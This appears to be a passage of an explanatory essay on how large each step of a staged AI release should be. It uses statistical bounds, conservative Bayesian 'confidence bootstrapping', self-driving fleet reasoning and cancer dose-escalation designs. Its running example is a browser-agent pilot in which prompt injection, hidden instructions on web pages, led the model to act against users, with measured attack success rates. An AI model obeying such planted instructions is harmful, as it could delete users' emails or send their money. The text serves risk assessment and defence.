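# How large each step should be in the staged release of capable AI systems

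## What a step in a staged release is

A staged release gives a new system to a few users first and to more users later, in steps. Software companies release updates this way, and doctors testing a new drug on people similarly raise the dose in steps. AI companies now do it with models they think could cause serious harm. Releasing in steps lets people discover what goes wrong while it can harm only a few, but it is unclear how large each step should be.

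One example is the browser extension that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began to trial in August 2025. It lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model obeys them as if the user had written them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in the company's own tests before it added new defences, and 11.2% of the time after. Anthropic admitted 1,000 subscribers to the trial and promised to widen access gradually. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the extension was available on every paid plan.

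The company had a good reason to start small, since internal tests cannot reproduce all the sites that people visit or the attacks they meet there. It gave no reason for choosing 1,000 users rather than 100 or 10,000. If those first thousand people use the extension for a month and nothing bad happens, does that justify letting in twice as many, ten times as many, or everyone?

The test results do not settle this. The 11.2% is the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody has aimed it at the model. How often ordinary users run into attacks can only be measured in real use. If, for illustration, one task in 10,000 involves a hostile page, then about one task in 89,000 ends in a successful attack, and a thousand users doing ten tasks a day each would see one roughly every nine days. If hostile pages are a hundred times rarer, the same users would go more than two years before the first successful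 attack, so a month without one would mean very little.

### Exposure, stages and gates

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur. One can count it in people, queries, tasks or user-days (one person with access for one day), and the right unit depends on the harm. Tasks are a natural unit for prompt injection, because the system could encounter a hostile page during each one. For deliberate misuse, counting people is often better, because the risk depends on how many of them have bad intentions.

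A stage is a period in which a system is available to a fixed group on fixed terms. The hold time is how long a stage must last before the next may begin. A gate is the condition, set in advance, that a stage must meet before the next may begin. Rollback means returning users to the earlier system or withdrawing their access.

Medicine has unusually clear examples. In *A Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of Single-Fraction Stereotactic Radiation Therapy*, doctors treated tumours that had spread to the liver with a single dose of radiation. They started at 35 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, and went up by 5 gray at a time. They moved to the next dose if none of the first seven patients had a serious toxic reaction within 90 days. If any did, they could still move up with at most two reactions among nine patients, three among twelve or four among fifteen. Each dose level is a stage, the reaction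 limits are the gate, and the 90 days are the hold time. The doctors can't roll back radiation a patient has already had, but they can stop giving that dose to others.

By comparison, the promise to widen the Chrome pilot as safety measures improved is a statement of intent, because it sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether the next stage should begin.

### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

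The expansion ratio is the exposure of the next stage divided by the exposure of the current stage. The cumulative multiple, written k, is the further exposure allowed divided by all the incident-free exposure so far. The two are equal on the first step, which is probably why people mix them up, but they differ on later steps.

With a k of 3 and a first stage of one unit of exposure, say 30,000 user-days, the second stage may contain 3 units if nothing goes wrong. The record then holds 1 + 3 = 4 units, so the third stage may contain 12. That brings the record to 16, so the fourth may contain 48. When every stage is as large as k permits, each stage from the third on is four times the size of the last. If a team instead triples every stage, the stages contain 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, and k falls from 3 towards 2.

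| Stage | Exposure if k stays at 3 | Expansion ratio | Exposure if each stage triples | Resulting k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 48 | 4 | 27 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 192 | 4 | 81 | 2.03 |

If each stage adds k times the existing record, a record of S units grows to (1 + k)S, and the expansion ratio settles at k + 1. A constant expansion ratio r (greater than 1) gives a k that approaches r − 1. Whether a step multiplies the last stage or the whole record hardly matters when steps are tenfold, but the difference compounds when they are small. Starting from 1 unit, ten steps of "twice the last stage" bring the total to 2,047, while ten steps of "twice everything so far" bring it to 59,049.

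The quantity k deserves particular attention because old evidence can be as useful as new. If a harm has the same small chance of occurring in every task, a clean task in January is as informative as one in June, and a rule based only on the latest stage discards the January evidence. This holds only while the system and its users stay much the same. Retraining the model, or releasing it to a very different public, can make much of the old record irrelevant. Because k counts incident-free exposure, a team that has had an incident needs another way to set the next step.

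An announcement that gives only the number of new users can understate the size of a step. Suppose a company with 1,000 users adds 3,000 more, and the existing users keep their access. There are three times as many new users as existing ones, but the next stage has 4,000 users in total. If it lasts as long as the first stage and people use the system as much, its exposure in user-days is four times as large.

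### Reach, strength of access and time

A step in a staged release can increase reach (how many people or organisations have access), strength of access (how much each user can do with the system), or time (how long they keep access). Strength of access depends on the system's capability, its permissions, and which safeguards are on. A single ratio may not show whether reach, strength or time increased.

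Exposure in tasks is the number of users, times the tasks each user sets per day, times the number of days. A step in reach or time increases exposure by adding more of the same kind of use. A step in strength of access instead changes the kind of use, and with it how likely a task is to end in harm and how bad the harm would be. A long clean record at the old strength may therefore be weak evidence about the new one.

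OpenAI's release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 was almost entirely a step in strength. Over nine months the company published four versions of increasing size, and anyone could download each one as it came out. Most releases combine different kinds of step. When Anthropic opened the Chrome extension to all paid plans, it increased both reach and strength of access, because it also let Claude approve its own actions where a classifier, a separate checking program, judged them safe. In the pilot, users had confirmed high-risk actions themselves unless they chose an experimental autonomous mode. Anthropic had much better defences by the time of the wider release. In its newer and harder test, with all safeguards running, it found that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against one recent model and none against several others. Still, if incidents rose after such a combined step, engineers would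 struggle to tell whether the new users or the new permissions had caused the increase.

The distinction matters when a stage is large for one kind of harm and small for another. Suppose fifty organisations each run two million queries. That is 100 million queries, against 2 million from a hundred thousand hobbyists who ask twenty questions each. Such heavy use by a few organisations is plausible. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 first partners in Project Glasswing, a restricted programme for finding software flaws, found more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks. For a fault that could occur in any query, a stage like this is large and provides a rich record. For misuse by malicious customers it is tiny, because it contains only fifty customers, all of them vetted. Both descriptions are correct, but giving only one assumes a particular harm without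 naming it.

Reach and strength can also move in opposite directions. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry over to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Moving from Mythos to Fable is a large step up in reach and a step down in strength, so the two releases can't be ordered on a single scale. More than 95% of Fable sessions triggered no handover, so for faults in everyday coding work, use of one version is decent evidence about the other. Use of Fable is much weaker evidence about what the public would do with the classifiers off.

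A release can also grow in time while the number of users stays the same. If a thousand users keep access for a year instead of a month, they produce 365,000 user-days instead of 30,000. By the definitions above, this is an enlargement of about twelve times, yet nobody has to announce a step. Giving 12,000 people access for a month produces nearly as many user-days, but if a harm takes six months to appear, it will not show up in that month, while it may show up during the thousand users' year. *Integrating artificial intelligence in drug discovery and early drug development* describes the same problem in cancer research, where classical trials choose a dose from very few patients over a short period and collect little information about long-term safety.

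### Where people already release in steps

In a dose-escalation trial, each step increases the strength of the treatment. Doctors give a starting dose to a small group, often of three patients, and if few enough have serious reactions, they give a higher dose to the next small group. The groups stay about the same size, so the number of people at risk grows slowly while the dose climbs. The investigators decide whether to raise the dose, but a protocol restricts their decision. In *A phase I study of the safety and activity of K-001*, a trial of a drug for pancreatic cancer, they had fixed all four dose levels in advance and could not open one until they had finished observing patients on the level below. They watch for toxicity severe enough to rule out a higher dose. For AI, such trials bear most directly on what capabilities and permissions a system should have, and less directly on how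 many people should have access to them.

In a canary release, a software team gives a change to a small share of its users or machines, the canary, and compares them with the rest, the control, before extending it to more. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends watching a few measures that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. If the canary does much worse than the control, the team pauses the release and rolls back the change, and software can decide to do this without waiting for a person. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) explains that companies typically pick the early users at random, which turns the whole release into a series of controlled experiments. Random selection is a considerable advantage because it makes the next users resemble the earlier ones.

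AI access tiers can increase both reach and strength, and the early users are not a random sample. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels: a default model for everyone, fewer refusals for vetted security workers, and a still more permissive model for specialists under stricter checks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats such arrangements as part of the work on "structured access", in which a developer offers a model through an interface that it can monitor and shut off. The paper proposes that regulators run the tiers instead of developers. In practice the developer usually decides, though not always alone. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI at first restricted one model to customers approved by the US administration. According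 to Quartz (2026), the general public got it in July 2026, again after government approval. Developers watch for misuse and for ways around the safeguards. They also check whether legitimate users can still do their normal work, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists among the things to learn from its preview.

Of the three practices, AI access has the least explicit rules about step size. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under European law, gives gradual expansion "based on post-market monitoring" as an example of a safety measure, but does not specify how gradual it should be. Even in software, Li and colleagues describe company guidelines for phased releases as "often ad-hoc and qualitative", so they set out to calculate the steps instead.

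### Too large and too small

A step can be too large or too small. If it is too large, a fault harms many people before anyone notices. In the browser extension example, the company might need a week to recognise an attack and switch the extension off. At the made-up rate of one bad task in 89,000, about one more person would fall victim during that week if the extension had 1,000 users, and nearly 800 would if it had a million. Google makes the same point about ordinary software, where a defect that breaks 20% of the requests it reaches breaks only 1% of all requests when it reaches 5% of traffic.

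The opposite error, making a step too small, is easier to overlook because the people it harms are harder to see. With ten users, the extension would produce one bad task about every two and a half years on average. A month-long stage of that size would almost certainly pass its gate whether or not the product was safe, so everyone would wait a month and learn almost nothing. Google's engineers warn that stopping a canary after a handful of queries gives no useful signal for a service whose queries vary a lot.

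Delay can also do harm. Li and colleagues count the benefits that users miss while a good feature is released slowly, which add up quickly for a company with thousands of releases a year. In medicine, delay harms identifiable patients. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* treats rapid escalation as a key principle because people in the low-dose groups may be getting too little of the drug to help them. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* cites a review of cancer drug trials in which 29% needed six or more increases to reach the final dose. With three patients at each level, six increases mean that at least eighteen people are treated below that dose. AI companies make a similar complaint. OpenAI objected that the government's restrictions kept its best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others. Anthropic expects that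 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

So caution does not always favour the smaller step, and the right size depends on three factors. The first is how much can be inferred from a clean record of a given length about the chance of harm in further use. The second is whether the harm can be undone. Anthropic can switch off a browser extension, but that will not restore the emails a hijacked model has deleted or return the money it has sent. The third is whether the risk per task changes with the number of users. The calculations above assumed that it does not, but attackers have little reason to plant hidden instructions across the web to target a thousand users, and more reason once there are millions.

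## How much further use an incident-free stage can justify

Suppose the thousand users in Anthropic's browser pilot each gave the extension ten tasks a day for a month, and no attack succeeded. Those 300,000 tasks without an incident would be good evidence that an incident is unlikely in any one task, but much weaker evidence that a bigger stage would pass without one, because even a small risk per task adds up over many more tasks.

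### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single use ends in an incident. Assume for now that p is the same for every use and that one use has no effect on the next. The probability of n uses in a row without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians often reject values of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so the largest p they would keep is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is 0.0498, so pn is about 3 and this largest p is about 3/n.

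By the rule of three, if a system completes n tasks without an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is about 3/n. After 300,000 tasks without an incident, the bound is about one incident per 100,000 tasks.

If the next stage contains k times as many uses as the record, a rate of 3/n would bring kn × 3/n = 3k incidents on average, which does not depend on n. A stage ten times the size of the record could therefore bring about 30 successful attacks, whether the record held 300,000 tasks or 300 million. A longer record lowers the bound on the rate, but the same multiple of a longer record is also a larger stage, and the two effects cancel. A longer record reduces the possible number of incidents only if the team lowers k. For a next stage of 3 million tasks, the bound allows an average of 30 incidents after a record of 300,000 tasks and three after a record of 3 million.

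The figure 3k is the highest average number of incidents that the record does not rule out. It is not a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95%" means that if the rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

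In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than cars with human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

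Jones (2025) asked in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, why anyone should assume a fleet of only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and the same fleet would cover the 275 million miles in under six months. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a large release, so the proof would come after the decision it was meant to inform.

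Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described the same difficulty in aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than three centuries of continuous flight by the whole fleet.

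Finding and fixing faults does not remove the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves rare ones that take ever longer to find. By the 130th failure, the test record was 70 times as long as the expected time to the next failure, and a system in that condition can't support a k anywhere near 1.

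### From a bound to a probability

Bayesian inference uses a clean record to calculate the probability that the next stage will also be clean. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p that describes what somebody believed before the record began, and updates it as evidence comes in.

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of m clean uses in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over all values of p, which is 1/(m + 1). The chance that a system with n clean uses will get through another kn is the chance of (1 + k)n clean uses divided by the chance of n. This equals (n + 1)/((1 + k)n + 1), or about 1/(1 + k) when n is large.

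So a next stage as large as the whole record has only an even chance of passing without incident. The chance is one in four for k = 3 and one in ten for k = 9. For a given k, the length of the record again makes no difference. To be 95% sure of a clean next stage, a team would have to keep k to 1/19. After a clean month, the same users could then continue for about a day and a half.

Nobody releases software on those terms, and the uniform prior poorly describes what developers know, because it implies a 50% chance that the first use will fail. A company that has tested its product for months has grounds to believe the chance is lower, but it is hard to include that belief in the calculation without making up a whole distribution.

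### Confidence bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to work out how much further use an incident-free stage can justify. In "confidence bootstrapping", some initial confidence justifies a little use, the clean record from that use justifies more, and so on. The paper's main example is a growing fleet of self-driving vehicles. The mathematics comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) and is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only as much of the prior as the evidence supports, and the method fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible.

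The assessor first states a single number, P, the probability that the system is free of the fault in question. A system without the fault will never produce the mishap, however much it is used. With probability 1 − P the system has the fault, and the assessor makes no claim about how often the fault causes the mishap.

Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the existing record without a mishap. The next stage is k times as long as the record, so a faulty system would get through both with probability x^(1+k). A fault-free system gets through both for certain. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the next stage will be clean, given that the record was:

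[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The value of x is unknown, but the expression equals 1 at both extremes. If x is 0, the fault strikes so often that it would have appeared in the record, so a clean record proves that the system is sound. If x is 1, the fault never strikes. The risk comes from intermediate values of x, where the fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next stage. Taking the minimum of the expression over all x from 0 to 1 gives a guarantee that holds however often the fault strikes.

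If P = 0.9 and k = 5, then out of 1,000 systems with the same credentials, 900 are sound and 100 have the fault. The chance of a clean next stage is lowest when x ≈ 0.69, which means that 69 of the faulty systems get through the record and 969 systems now look equally good. In a next stage five times as long, about 58 of those 69 have a mishap. That is 6% of the 969, so the chance of a clean next stage is at least 0.94, compared with one in six under the uniform prior.

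Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a mixture of faults with different rates cannot make the result worse than the worst single rate does. If fault rates vary among faulty systems, those that get through the record without an incident tend to have the lowest rates. They therefore do better in the next stage than a group with one shared rate and the same chance of getting through the record.

They also warn against keeping P but assuming a uniform distribution for the failure rate of faulty systems. This assumption is far too optimistic, though it looks cautious because a faulty system would fail half the time on average. Faults that severe would show up almost at once, so even a short clean record seems to rule them out. With P = 0.9, k = 5 and 1,000 clean uses, this prior puts the risk of a mishap in the next stage at about 1 in 11,000, compared with 1 in 17 under the least favourable prior.

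### Why large multiples rest on prior confidence

Bishop and colleagues tabulate the P that an assessor needs before the record begins in order to reach a given confidence that the next stage will be clean. These are some of their values:

| Cumulative multiple k | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
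| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The 95% column shows how much a clean record adds to a team's confidence. When k is 0.2, a team that thinks its system is only 50% likely to be sound can still be 95% sure of a clean next stage. When k is 1, the team needs to be 82% sure that the system is sound, and the clean record adds the other 13 percentage points. The record adds about two points when k is 10 and almost nothing when k is 100.

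A stage a hundred times the size of the record (k = 100) can expose faults that the record had hardly any chance of exposing. The least favourable fault has about a 95% chance of causing no incident during the record, but is almost certain to cause one in the next stage. A clean record is only weak evidence against such a fault, so the team has to rely on what it believed at the start. Bishop and colleagues say that their reasoning does not create new evidence.

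A company that goes from a thousand users to a hundred thousand after one month without incidents is therefore relying on its pre-release tests, even if it cites the pilot. That may be reasonable if the tests are good, but the pilot has contributed little to the decision, at least for rare incidents.

Prior confidence has a similar effect on the problem that Kalra and Paddock posed. According to Bishop and colleagues, someone already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles needs only 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that it meets the target. Strigini points out in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that with a prior confidence of only 10%, the Bayesian calculation requires more miles than the RAND study did.

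Small multiples can still produce fast growth, because each incident-free stage enlarges the record. Strigini notes that a fleet can grow exponentially this way while the confidence at each step stays the same.

If P really is 0.9, the chance that the system never has a mishap, over any amount of use, is at least 0.9. Multiplying together the 0.94 for each of ten steps would give only a 54% chance of getting through them all. That figure is too low because the least favourable fault is a different one at each step, and no single system can have all of them.

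### Growth uses up the calendar

The multiple k limits the amount of further use, but managers plan in months. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the further use that a record supports, and calculate how long it lasts for fleets that grow in different ways. Their fleets are invented, so the results illustrate the mathematics but don't test it.

If the fleet stays the same size and k = 5, one year without incidents supports five more years. If a factory instead adds vehicles at a constant rate, cumulative use grows with the square of time, so the record supports a further period of only √(k + 1) − 1 times the period so far. This factor is 1.45 for k = 5, so one year without incidents supports only about a year and a half more. For k = 10 it is 2.32. The factor does not depend on the production rate.

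The horizon changes abruptly when the production rate changes. After five incident-free years of steady production with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. Doubling production at that point cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling cuts it to 4.5. The horizon then recovers as the larger fleet adds to the record, and in the fourfold case it is back at 7.2 years by year eight.

Another of their examples is closer to a software release. Five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine, run as a pilot for two years, and then a factory begins to add ten a month. The pilot's record would support ten more years of use by the original five vehicles, but only about ten months of use by the growing fleet. If the factory instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the record always supports at least 15.4 more months of use. The manufacturer reaches full production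 a year later, but it always has at least five more months to notice trouble before the fleet's use exceeds what the record supports.

This is a reason for an AI company to state how long a permission lasts. A record of 30,000 user-days at k = 5 supports 150,000 more, which is five months of use by the original thousand users but only 15 days by ten thousand. If the company admits the ten thousand and does not review the record again for a quarter, they will have accumulated about 900,000 user-days, six times what the record supported.

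### Where P comes from

The guarantee depends on P, which has to come from evidence that existed before the release. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. An organisation may have built similar products by the same process and found them sound over long use, or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch. They concede that few organisations have such data. Confidence in software has also sometimes been badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

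A high P is most plausible for something simple in a controlled setting. Bishop and colleagues' example is a safety monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. They don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car driven by machine learning on public roads is free of faults. In AI products, a few lines of ordinary code that stop an agent from making payments might deserve a high P, but a language model's learned resistance to hidden instructions does not. For the Chrome extension, P was literally zero, since attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time in Anthropic's tests.

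In a weaker version for such cases, P is the probability that the failure rate is so low that it would hardly matter over the period in question. For example, suppose a developer is 80% confident that its test cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance that the next stage will be incident-free. The table then gives k = 3. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. It could have run twelve in the third month, since the record by then held four vehicle-months. If all 13 vehicle-months pass without incident, they support 39 more, or 4.3 months of driving by nine cars.

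This approximation holds only while total use is small. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the first 100 vehicle-months carry an accident risk of about 1%, even if the cars are as safe as the developer hopes. As use grows beyond that, this remaining accident rate begins to matter, and the developer needs new evidence that the rate is even lower.

The weaker version is still demanding for the browser extension. Five times the existing record is 1.5 million tasks. For the leftover risk over those tasks to be about 1%, attacks could succeed in no more than one task in 150 million. If 11.2% of attacks succeed, hostile pages could appear in no more than about one task in 17 million. Anthropic would need to be 92% confident of that in advance to be about 94% sure of an incident-free next stage. It is hard to see what could have justified such confidence in 2025. This suggests that "no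 incidents at all" was the wrong target for prompt injection, and that the company had to decide how many incidents it could accept.

### When the calculation fails

All of this assumes that the chance of failure stays constant and that uses are independent. Real failures often cluster. A car may make several mistakes in a sudden storm, and one corrupted file can spoil every later step of an agent's work. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to cases where the assessor suspects such dependence. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence in the system is too low, a long record without failures can eventually reduce that confidence. In some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few.

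A long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable, or that its successes come in long runs and its failures will come close together later. A few scattered failures at least make the second explanation less likely.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate the earlier experience. Bishop and colleagues agree that for vehicles under rapid development their model holds only between upgrades, unless the manufacturer can show that a change does no harm. This limit matters a great deal for AI companies, which often update their models and safeguards. Strigini (2025), replying in the same discussion, accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails when every past mile counts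 in full would also fail if some of those miles were excluded.

The method stops working after a single incident. Once a system has failed, the probability that it is free of the fault is zero, and the prior sets no limit on how bad the fault may be. In classical statistics, one incident in n uses has a much smaller effect, raising the 95% upper bound on the incident rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The results differ so much because the incident changes the record only slightly but eliminates the prior confidence that the system was fault-free, which had provided most of the justification for further use.

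Strigini and Povyakalo count this fragility as an advantage because engineers withdraw a supposedly faultless product after a failure and look for the cause. But a product that needs to be only acceptably safe will eventually have mishaps. A system that meets a target of one mishap in a million uses still has about a 10% chance of one in its first 100,000 uses, and an even chance by about 700,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that their method can't distinguish bad luck from a sign of a worse system when such a mishap occurs. Zhao and colleagues have a conservative method that accepts records with a few failures, but it bounds the failure rate and does not directly give the size of the next stage.

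### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, rejects the whole approach of earning confidence through exposure. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that it puts other road users at undue risk. His criticism covered both phased deployment and arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which is close to what P expresses. His conclusion, as summarized in *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), is that testing for safety with no driver in the car is itself unsafe, and bootstrapping won't fix that.

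He is right about a team that relies on its record alone. With P = 0, the guaranteed chance of a clean next stage is zero for any k. The record stays free of incidents only if the system was safe to begin with, and if it wasn't, the public finds out by being hurt. Bishop and colleagues would agree, since they require substantial confidence before the first vehicle leaves the factory.

The method also answers part of the charge about undue risk by putting a number on the risk. A regulator can refuse a 6% chance of a mishap. But the mathematics can't show whether 6% is acceptable to pedestrians who never agreed to take part, or whether the evidence supports P. If a developer claims 0.92 when the evidence supports only 0.5, the guarantee for k = 5 drops from 95% to 65%, and an incident-free first stage would do little to reveal the mistake. This is a serious weakness because the developer usually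 supplies the estimate and wants to expand.

Koopman himself proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An earlier paper, Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), gives an idea of what this involves. It accepts that developers will have to deploy before they can be certain, and that data from the road must then reduce the uncertainty. But it holds that even a small pilot requires a reasoned expectation of safety, based on testing, rigorous engineering and a sound safety culture. On this point the two camps are closer than the talk suggests. Both want strong evidence before even limited exposure, and they differ mainly over whether anyone can express that evidence as a probability.

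Koopman and Wagner want developers to track near misses and other warning signs, which a count of mishaps leaves out, and to act on them without waiting for a crash. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so a stage too small to produce an accident may still produce many near misses. For the browser extension, Anthropic could count the times the model began to follow a hidden instruction before a safeguard stopped it. A stage could then fail its gate before any user lost an email or a payment.

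## How dose-escalation trials choose the next dose

A dose-escalation trial gives progressively stronger doses to a few people at a time, whereas the calculations for self-driving fleets assume increasing use of an unchanged car. If three patients take a dose unharmed, that is weak evidence that the dose is safe and only indirect evidence about the next one. Doctors have spent more than fifty years working out how to choose the next dose with so little information.

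A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people, and in cancer research its main purpose is to find a dose for later trials. The protocol defines a dose-limiting toxicity, a reaction bad enough to count against raising the dose, and a period in which to watch for it, often the first cycle of treatment. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the chance of such a reaction stays at or below a chosen target. That target is usually around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*.

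So the doctors expect perhaps a quarter of patients to react badly to the dose they finally choose. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces this tolerance to older chemotherapy. The effect of those drugs rose steeply with the dose, and patients with a life-threatening disease and no good alternative would accept considerable side effects.

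### The 3+3 design

The most common design is the 3+3, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Three patients start on the same dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up. If two or three have one, the trial stops. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. When a trial stops, the doctors normally treat the next dose down as the maximum tolerated dose.

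Let p be the true chance of a dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose. The first three patients all avoid one with probability (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them has a toxicity and none of the next three does is 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The chance of moving up is the sum of the two, which is 91% if p is 10%, 49% if p is 30% and still 17% if the dose seriously harms half of all patients.

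A pass is weak evidence that a dose is safe. The 95% upper bound on the true toxicity rate is 63% after no toxicities in three patients, and still 58% after one in six. The design limits the risk by making each dose only moderately stronger than one that has already passed, and by giving it to at most six people before the doctors decide what to do next.

The rule also often errs on the side of caution. Suppose six doses have true toxicity rates of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The 3+3 design aims for a rate of about 20%, according to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, so the fourth dose is the right one. An exact calculation shows that the trial would choose it 43% of the time, a lower dose 38% of the time and a higher one 19% of the time. The trial would treat about 17 patients on average, of whom ten would get less than the right dose and three or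 four would get more.

### How large the steps are

The 3+3 rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much. Many cancer trials set the size of each increase with a "modified Fibonacci" sequence. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), each number is the sum of the previous two, and the increase from one number to the next settles at about 61%. In the modified version, the increases shrink, typically from 100% to 67%, 50% and then 33% for every later step. Some versions add a 40% step before the 33% ones.

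Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, checked the doses used in 81 trials that claimed to follow this sequence. The median increases were 100%, 50% and then about 33%, so the typical trial was slightly more cautious than the formula. But the increase to the fifth dose ranged from 20% to 500%. In one trial, which apparently doubled the dose at every step, the twelfth dose was 2,048 times the first, compared with 49 times under the formula. Penel and Kramar recommend dropping the term "modified Fibonacci" and listing the doses instead.

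Steps that shrink as the dose rises are a compromise between speed and overshoot. If one dose is tolerable and the next is not, the size of the step limits the overdose, so patients may receive almost twice the highest tolerable dose after a doubling but at most a third too much after a 33% step. Using small steps throughout would take far too long. Raising a dose 49-fold takes six doublings or fourteen steps of 33%, and with three patients at each level, the smaller steps would require at least 24 more patients, most of them on doses too low to help. The modified Fibonacci sequence takes eleven steps, with the largest at low doses, where doctors expect little harm.

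In 1997, after analysing 20 trials of nine drugs, Simon and colleagues proposed accelerated titration, a faster way through the low doses. One patient takes each dose, and the dose doubles until one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or two have moderate reactions. The trial then changes to groups of three and steps of about 40%. *A Phase 1/2 trial of SRA737 (a Chk1 inhibitor)* followed much the same plan for a cancer drug, except that a single moderate reaction enlarged the group. After that, the dose typically rose by 25–75% at a time.

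At any given dose, testing only one patient is riskier than using the 3+3 rule. If the true toxicity rate is 40%, a one-patient test would pass the dose 60% of the time, while the 3+3 rule would pass it only 31% of the time. The one-patient method makes up for this by also counting moderate reactions, much as Koopman and Wagner want developers of self-driving cars to count near misses. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* reports that the method leaves fewer patients on ineffective doses without significantly increasing dose-limiting toxicities.

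### Designs that use a model

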